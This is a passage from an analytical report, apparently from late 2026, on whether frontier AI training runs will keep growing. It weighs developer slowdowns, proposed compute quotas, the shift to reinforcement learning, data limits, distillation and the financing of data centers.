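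SpaceX can also take the chips back. Musk described the original agreement as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX wanted to be able to reclaim capacity if its own needs grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Under the October terms, either company can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX would give up a lot of money. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion.

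### Developers that hold back on purpose

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Many signers wanted to be able to slow down later if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, but the letter included no request to stop training.

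One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In an essay OpenAI published on September 6, he argued that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, The Next Web reports. On the same day, Huang, whose company supplies OpenAI, announced the 400,000 additional GPUs, promising the hardware for a much larger run.

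On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Stopping a release doesn't reduce training compute, because the developer has already trained the model, but it does mean that outsiders may learn of a larger run late or not at all.

Anthropic went further. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, but he called pausing AI development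 altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*).

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint and adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released new models on schedule in September and November. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the article concedes, so Anthropic probably did move something.

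In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because research continues during the delay. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. If it continued to do so while AI took over AI research, the forecasting model projects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

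*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This result is similar to the earlier one, but it uses the same group's model and so is not independent confirmation.

These estimates concern what AI can do. The effect on training compute is easier to work out. A run that starts six weeks late finishes about six weeks late, so it would have to be 17% to 20% larger to stay on a trend of four- to fivefold growth a year. Anthropic might manage that, since it expected SpaceX to deliver the rest of its leased capacity in December, and a run that starts in January could therefore have more chips available than one that started in November.

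A delay at one company also leaves the others free to set the record. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so any one of them that waits risks falling behind. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in a post quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued that the danger was already great enough to make stopping rational for a single lab, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. If the leading developers all came to share that view, they would delay at the same time, and having several companies able to do a record run would do little to keep training compute growing.

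### Rules that would send compute to inference

Some people want the government to limit training, and AI Futures Project proposes doing so by restricting how AI companies divide their compute. In the strictest version, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave idle any chips they couldn't use that way. No one could train a new frontier model, but companies could keep earning money from their existing models.

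A looser version would require companies to use 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the results and most of the code from that research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. Independent auditors with wide access to the companies would check the split. Anthropic used at most 34% of its compute for paying and free users in the first half of 2026, so it would have to more than double that share.

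Even the 5% allowance could be enough for a large training run. If OpenAI has 6.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 5% is 340,000, or about 136,000 GB200 chips. That is more than Astra needed, though a developer that used the whole allowance for one run would have none left for experiments. A run on 400,000 GB200 chips would use about 15% of the fleet, which would break the rule if auditors applied it day by day. If they averaged over a year, a 90-day run of that size would comply, because it would use less than 4% of the year's compute. A rule meant to prevent larger runs would therefore need either a limit on any single run or a short averaging period.

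Companies could also get around the quotas by selling inference to another firm that used it to generate training data, then buying the data back. AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data, and would rely partly on whistleblowers for enforcement. The group also wants safety research published, because it is hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable. Companies would have little reason to disguise such work as safety research if they had to share the results with every competitor. But strict publication rules might discourage safety researchers from testing a company's best models, because the published results could reveal how the company built them.

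Opponents of a limit in the United States worry that it would let China take the lead. AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. If those estimates are right, the United States could keep its lead under a temporary limit, but not under an indefinite one without an agreement with China.

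Another objection is that a quota on how companies use chips doesn't stop them from buying more. If a developer's fleet kept growing fourfold a year during a one-year limit, its first training run afterward could be four times as large without taking a larger share of the fleet. The quota would then postpone the next generation of models and might make it larger. AI Futures Project raises this danger mainly for long international agreements, where unused training capacity could build up for years and then cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

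Amodei instead prefers a rule that would let the government block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland favors limits on the compute used for AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and said senators would act if they refused. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported that Democrats plan to pursue laws on independent testing and company liability when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Such laws could slow releases and make companies more cautious, but they would not cap training compute, and a training run on Abilene's chips could start before Congress passed any law.

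### A late run and a run that never happens

The argument for one more generation can hold despite a long delay, because the definition of a generation sets no deadline. On the earlier assumptions, OpenAI could train a model on 400,000 chips and release it in July or August 2027. If it also waited six weeks, the release would come between mid-August and mid-October. That might be too late to stay on the old growth trend, which required such a model by early September, but the training run would be just as large.

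While outsiders wait for a training run, it can be hard to tell whether it is late or abandoned. OpenAI set its next record about eighteen months after GPT-4.5, with Astra. In between, after GPT-5's smaller training run in 2025, an observer could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had given up on larger ones. During such a wait, the most useful evidence is whether the developer keeps a suitable cluster together and whether its reason for waiting could stop applying. Amodei gave a new start date and conditions for meeting it, so Anthropic's run looks late rather than canceled.

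Colossus 1 is the clearer case of a site where a record-setting training run won't happen. Newer chips have made it a poor choice for one, and it becomes less attractive every month. But SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2 rather than giving it up. Preventing such a run everywhere would take a lasting rule, a lasting agreement among developers, or a lasting preference for other uses of the chips.

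SpaceX's next decision will be easier to observe than Anthropic's. If SpaceX gives notice in January to get chips back for Grok, the first of them could be available for training by early April 2027.

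## Whether training methods will still call for larger runs

A developer with enough chips still needs a reason to train a larger model, and in 2025 OpenAI found a better use for its compute. GPT-5, released that August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier, even though OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing. This is the clearest such case so far at a leading developer, and a change in training method explains much of it.

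### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The post-training techniques that developers found in 2024 taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using them could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. It illustrates the saving in dollars:

| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning techniques | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
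| With them | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are also too low to be GPT-4.5's actual cost. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $480 million.

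At 35% utilization, the same ranges for chips and days imply 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gave no figure for GPT-5, but the AI and chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built it on the same base model as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even with the highest figure for GPT-4o and the lowest for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would have needed another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training to match GPT-4.5, more than its base model took. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training used 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model.

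Epoch AI's table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP suggests a smaller gap. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵, so post-training that used about 70% as much compute as the base model would have closed it. But these estimates are weaker evidence than the evidence about the cluster, because they appear to come from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and would tend to underestimate a model that performed badly for its size, as GPT-4.5 did.

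Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Post-training takes much trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs high-quality training tasks that take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

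SemiAnalysis says that post-training alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months, and that the company has since "fixed their pretraining problems". This hints that OpenAI had trouble training a better base model. If so, the dip was less of a choice than Epoch AI's account suggests. The dip is temporary under either explanation, but technical trouble can come back at any new scale, and nobody can predict it from the price of post-training.

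### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because it expected OpenAI to learn how to post-train larger models.

A year later, OpenAI called Astra its largest training run. It may have meant the number of chips rather than the number of operations, but the forecast holds either way unless the run was very short. With 100,000 GB200 chips at 35% utilization, Astra would have passed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rough estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, after 40 days, and the top of GPT-4.5's estimated range after 65 days.

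The prediction was almost certainly right, but it was also fairly safe, because it had no deadline and OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-6. The company first released several models with numbers between 5 and 6, and it may have saved the name GPT-6 for a larger run.

Epoch AI's broader expectation that training compute would return to its old growth trend has been less accurate. If Astra took 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew about 1.7-fold a year between GPT-4.5 and Astra. If OpenAI trained Astra in 8-bit arithmetic, the growth was about 2.8-fold a year, still well below the old trend of four- to five-fold. You's own forecast, that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, can't be judged yet because OpenAI hasn't said how much of Astra's compute went into pretraining.

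### Why post-training stops being cheap

Developers could increase post-training compute very quickly in 2025 because they started from so little. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to the cheaper model in its example and leaves pretraining unchanged.

| Month | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
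| 0 | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | |
| 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 1.8-fold |
| 8 | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | 5.5-fold |
| 12 | $20 million | $2 billion | $2.02 billion | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute costs $18 million, the third costs $1.8 billion, and a fourth would take post-training to $20 billion, more than twice what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2025. Once post-training makes up most of the run, it can grow only about as fast as the compute the developer can spare. Growing tenfold every four months means growing a thousandfold a year, while the largest single site has been growing 3.3-fold a year.

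At that point, developers can no longer use post-training to avoid large runs. A developer that wants a much better model has to pay for more total compute, whichever stage uses it. According to Transformer, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made a similar prediction in 2025, writing that pretraining would matter again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

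The best recent figures come from Cursor, which makes AI coding software and is one of the companies using Colossus 2. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) 20-fold on an unchanged base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published three months later, reports that 85% of that model's compute went to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That is nearly six times the compute used for the original pretraining. The share for RL alone is lower, because Cursor also continued pretraining the model on code.

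Composer 2.5 was still a small run, even though post-training made up a high share of its compute. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens would take 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, the total was 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the split for their largest models, and a company that starts from someone else's base model will naturally have a high share of post-training.

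Cursor's next step fits Epoch AI's reasoning well. In May 2026 it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times the total compute. That would be 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a new generation for Cursor but smaller than Astra.

A cluster also does less arithmetic per day when it spends more time on reinforcement learning, because most of that work is generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its method for costing training runs, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. Suppose Astra had been all pretraining, and a run on four times as many chips spent half its time on reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, 12.5% and 25%, the larger run would do three times as many operations instead of four, which could make it arguable rather than clear that the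 run is a new generation. Astra did include some reinforcement learning, so the actual loss should be smaller.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra reinforcement learning pays off. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may get a single grade after many thousands of tokens. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by Toby Ord, argues that developers have moved to a much less efficient kind of training, while pretraining has grown only about tenfold since GPT-4. Epoch AI replies that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Cursor's results kept improving as it increased reinforcement learning 20-fold, but it measured them on its own benchmark.

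A related doubt is that reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, describes an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in the first few attempts, but the original base models overtook them after somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Astra's results make a tight limit of this kind hard to believe. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and produced new results on the gaps between prime numbers. However, Astra may also have had a better base model, so these results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

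Developers have a reason to use more compute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only draws out what the base model knows. In the first case they can do more reinforcement learning, and in the second they can pretrain a larger base model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better after more pretraining. The case for larger runs would be weaker if the base model tightly limited what reinforcement learning could achieve and developers lacked the data to improve that model.

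### When text and training tasks run short

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that good text will run out sooner than people used to think because developers now build sparse models. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A sparse model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so it has more parameters for the same arithmetic and gives better results for the same training compute. But to get the most from that compute, it needs more text per active parameter (one used to process a given token).

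The essay's estimates are about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, 120 per active parameter when one-eighth of the parameters are active, and 240 when one thirty-second are. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so:

tokens needed = √(training compute × tokens per active parameter ÷ 6)

The table gives the result in trillions of tokens, assuming that all the compute goes into pretraining.

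| Run | Dense | One-eighth active | One thirty-second active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Astra, estimated) | 70 | 120 | 170 |
| 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP (400,000 chips) | 130 | 230 | 330 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 580 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The amount of text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a run with four times the compute needs only twice the text. In 2025 two large open models had training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. The essay cites an experiment in which repeating data up to about five times worked nearly as well as using new data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. For the 400,000-chip run with one-eighth of the parameters active, five passes over 46 trillion tokens would be enough, or over 33 trillion if half the compute went to reinforcement learning.

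By contrast, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the highest sparsity would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which is unlikely to work well, according to the essay. The shortage of data is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that compute will keep growing in later generations than in the next one.

This calculation is weak on repetition, because the experiment used less than a trillion tokens. One reader objected that a dataset of 40 trillion tokens probably repeats the same ideas many times already, so further passes might add little. A reply noted that new text can be worse than old text. In that experiment, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it.

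Developers who run short of text can still use more compute for training. They can train a larger model on the same text, add video, or generate new text with existing models. They can also use a less sparse model, which needs less text but more compute to reach the same quality. The extra compute would improve the model less than it would with unlimited fresh text, and at some point it might not be worth the price.

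Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program or another model can grade, and Epoch AI names the supply of these tasks as another possible bottleneck. Cursor has found two partial remedies. It uses earlier versions of its model to set up and check new training tasks automatically, and it treats users' reactions to the model's work as grades, releasing an improved version several times a day. Both suit coding, where software can check much of the work and users give quick feedback. Tasks that take weeks, or that only experts can judge, will be harder to supply.

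### When a smaller run is good enough

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes that training becomes four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match Astra a year later with 25,000 of the same chips instead of 100,000. With 400,000 chips, it could do a run with 16 times Astra's effective compute.

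The usual reply to the efficiency objection is that developers will use the savings to train better models. Customers doing difficult work want the best model, and competitors soon learn the same methods, so a company that only cuts costs will fall behind. Anthropic may have taken this approach. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude Opus 4, about a year later, took perhaps four times as much compute, but that estimate is speculative and partly assumes that Anthropic scaled up.

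Developers don't always put efficiency savings into a larger run straight away. OpenAI had a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency but trained GPT-5 in a smaller run, because it couldn't yet use the new methods at full scale in the time it had. A developer may also prefer to spend first on finding better methods. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" the result. Efficiency gains are therefore more likely to delay a large run than to replace it, at least while a better model earns more than it costs.

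A developer can also get better answers by letting an existing model think for longer. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for problems a model can solve this way, longer thinking is often more cost-effective than more reinforcement learning. But the developer pays for training once and for longer thinking every time someone uses the model, so the case for training gets stronger as usage grows.

### When a large model teaches a small one

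In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model learns much of what the large one can do and costs far less to run. A company can therefore release smaller models for years while its largest training runs keep growing.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, still requires a large run to train the teacher. A better teacher usually produces better students, and students that need less compute free up chips that the developer can use to train the next teacher. This argument is weaker when the student belongs to a competitor. If rivals can copy most of a large model's abilities from its answers, the company that paid for the training benefits less and has less reason to pay for another large run.

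Not every good small model is distilled from a larger one. Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not involve any larger or more expensive model.

When distillation plays a part, whether training compute grew can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and keeps it private. The teacher has 2 trillion active parameters, so generating a token takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP, and generating 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then trains a student on that data with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and releases it.

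| What counts toward the student | Total (FLOP) | Compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 times |
| Its own training and writing the data | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 times |
| The same, plus a fifth of the teacher's training | 8.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 times |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 times |

The third rule would make sense if the teacher had five students. Counting the full compute for each student would give a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although the developer used only 4.4 × 10²⁷ in all. Counting each model's own training avoids that error and still treats the private teacher as a new generation. But outsiders would see only the students and might conclude that training compute had fallen.

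Astra has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute those supervisors used. Including it would increase Astra's total, which wouldn't change the verdict on the GPT-6 forecast but would mean the next generation needs more compute to exceed that total.

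## Whether investment will last long enough

Whether a fall in investment could stop the next, larger training run depends largely on how much of its cost companies have already paid.

### Money spent, committed and announced

The owners of finished clusters, such as most of Abilene, have already spent the money. Owners of sites under construction have signed contracts with builders, chip suppliers and lenders, but most of the payments are still to come. Some announced sites are little more than land and a plan.

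Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion for a 1 GW data center covers land, buildings, power, cooling and all the computing equipment, according to Asianet Newsable. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centers. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a similar split from the investment firm Bernstein, with mechanical and electrical systems taking close to a third. If Huang's $50 billion were divided at Google's ratio, the computing equipment would cost about $32.5 billion and everything else about $17.5 billion.

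| 1 GW site | Already paid | Left to pay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | $50 billion | running costs only | 0% |
| Half the construction done, no chips bought | about $9 billion | about $41 billion | 83% |
| Land only (assumed to cost $0.5 billion) | $0.5 billion | $49.5 billion | 99% |

Only about a sixth of the money has been spent at a half-built site, because the chips come last. That share depends on the price of the servers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with servers accounting for 60%. Its method implies an upfront server cost of about $21 billion, in which case 29% of Huang's $50 billion would already have been spent.

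Running a finished site is cheap by comparison. Epoch AI's figures for electricity prices and usage imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion a year, or $150 million for a 90-day training run.

A fall in spending therefore affects announced sites first and finished ones last. A company that cancels a site when it has only the land avoids almost the whole bill and loses very little, while switching off a finished cluster saves mostly electricity and gives up everything the chips could earn. Lenders have similar preferences, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, in which a credit strategist at the bank SMBC says that investors favor data centers close to completion and demand more compensation for the others.

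Contracts make the middle group harder to cancel than the table suggests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion of planned spending. About 80% of that spending either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the computing. But a contract can be signed before all the cash arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's chips in which lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as the racks are delivered.

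### What the largest builders are spending

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Microsoft's quarterly results from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

| Company | Third quarter (billions) | Forecast for 2026 (billions) | Guidance for 2027 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
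|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 | about $220 | "meaningfully more" | negative |
| Google | $51.4 | $195–205 | "increase significantly" | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 | about $170 | no dollar figure | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 | $135–145 | no dollar figure | negative |

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries from suppliers, not a shortage of money.

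Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026) show annual capital expenditure at the five large builders rising by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, has the weakest finances of the five. The other four hold large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In October one of Oracle's bonds yielded 7.24%, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*.

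In May, Epoch AI wrote that capital expenditure already took most of the large companies' operating profits. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew by 23%. Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, which would make free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) negative. This happened, according to Goldman Sachs figures in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

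The largest builders now need outside money to keep expanding, but they can fund most of their spending themselves. Bank of America forecasts that they could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If lenders and shareholders covered none of that gap, the companies would have to cut their plans by 14%, but they could still spend about $1 trillion, well above the 2026 level. This assumes that their other business holds up and that they don't have large debts to repay.

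### What OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Compute spending | about $50 billion planned for 2026 | about $18.8 billion in nine months |
| Funds at the end of September | more than $130 billion | about $132 billion |
| Long-term commitments | about $750 billion by 2030 | $901 billion by 2045 |

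Anthropic's compute bill is rising quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports an increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) attributes $2 billion of the third-quarter costs to a donation-matching program that used no cash.

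Most of Anthropic's commitments fall due years from now. It must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It could pay the first year's bill from the money it held in September, without any revenue or the $81 billion from its stock market listing.

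OpenAI's position is weaker. Its annualized revenue, a measure based on current subscriptions and recent usage, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI also cut the size of its latest funding round. Its commitments through 2030 average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue.

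### The case for a break in 2027

Lenders can change their minds quickly, as they did about CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. In June it sold bonds that yielded 9.675%, but by mid-October their price had fallen so far that a buyer would earn 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. The higher yield doesn't raise the interest CoreWeave pays on those bonds, but it shows what lenders would charge for a similar new loan. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, the yield on one CoreWeave bond briefly approached 18%, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reports.

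CoreWeave can't easily stop borrowing. It has about $50 billion of debt, and analysts expect it to spend about as much each year from 2027 to 2030, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. In its most recent quarter, it took in nearly $2.6 billion and lost $626 million. The research firm Gartner predicts that costs like these will force more than 80% of companies like it to give up their independence.

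Suppliers also finance their customers. NVIDIA holds $99 billion of its customers' shares, including its stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web, and it has promised through April 2032 to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, has gone further by agreeing, in effect, to lend Anthropic money for equipment leases. Anthropic can cover the lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that Broadcom can convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

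These arrangements make demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to pay from their own earnings, and they spread losses when a customer fails. If OpenAI cut its spending, Oracle and CoreWeave would lose a major customer, and NVIDIA would sell fewer chips while its OpenAI shares lost value. Lenders could then become more cautious about Anthropic too. But the arrangements probably help a training run in the next year, because NVIDIA and Broadcom have a strong interest in keeping large customers in business and more money to do so than those customers' other creditors.

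### The case that money will keep coming

Customers are paying for much of this capacity. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times what it was in the same period of 2025. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and that customers had signed contracts for another $561 billion. But Anthropic alone has promised Google about $121 billion, so perhaps a fifth of that backlog depends on one young company. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

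Rental prices are better evidence of scarcity, because a glut of finished clusters would push them down. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026. Demand still exceeded supply in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its long-term prices. As long as demand exceeds supply, a lender that has to take over a cluster can expect to find another tenant.

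Lenders also seem to distinguish between a weak company and a good project. On December 3, the day before CoreWeave's bond yield approached 18%, investors were eager to lend it $4.35 billion at about three percentage points above the benchmark rate. Chips that serve a contract with Meta secure that loan, while the bonds are unsecured. Similarly, lenders in Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee and 5.75% on most of the rest, though part of the difference reflects who gets paid first.

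That deal came before the October sell-off, when money was easier to raise. Since then Anthropic has arranged another $63 billion for equipment, and Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion between October 29 and mid-November. Risky builders now pay more to borrow, but credit is still available. For the large companies, shareholders may limit spending before lenders do. Google's shares fell 10% after it reported negative free cash flow, while shares of Microsoft, whose free cash flow was still positive, rose more than 5%.

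### What a bankruptcy would do to a finished cluster

The most serious objection to counting finished clusters as safe is that one company can build a cluster while another rents it, and either could fail. The price of insurance against a default gives a rough idea of the odds. The yearly chance of default is about the yearly price of the insurance divided by the share of the debt that lenders expect to lose if there is a default, conventionally 60%.

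CoreWeave in October: 12% ÷ 0.6 = 20% a year

Oracle in November: 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5% a year

A 20% annual risk of default adds up to about 63% over five years, close to the 60% chance that The Daily Upside reports for CoreWeave. The true chances are probably lower, because investors charge extra for bearing risk. But none of the seven largest NVIDIA sites belongs to CoreWeave, and for Abilene the relevant default risk is Oracle's.

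If the owner of a finished cluster failed while its tenant kept paying, creditors would have a strong reason to keep the chips running. At Huang's figure of $40 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, even a tenth of normal revenue would be more than six times the electricity bill. Many deals also put the chips, the lease and the debt into a separate company, so the parent's bankruptcy doesn't automatically include them. A dispute over who controls the site could still delay a training run by months.

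A tenant's failure would be worse for training. Google has agreed to support some of the leases behind Anthropic's data centers, and at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, it can pay missed rent and take over the lease. Broadcom can take over Anthropic's chip lease or have the racks sold. These measures would keep the chips in use, but a sale could split up a training cluster, and a new tenant might use the cluster only to serve customers. Colossus 1 went from training to inference when SpaceX leased it out, though SpaceX was not bankrupt. NVIDIA chips should be easier to pass on than TPUs, which fewer developers know how to use.

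If OpenAI failed, Abilene would probably have new users within months, but its 400,000 chips might never all be used in a single training run. The next generation of models would depend on Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, all of which would find it harder to raise money.

### How large and how early a fall would have to be

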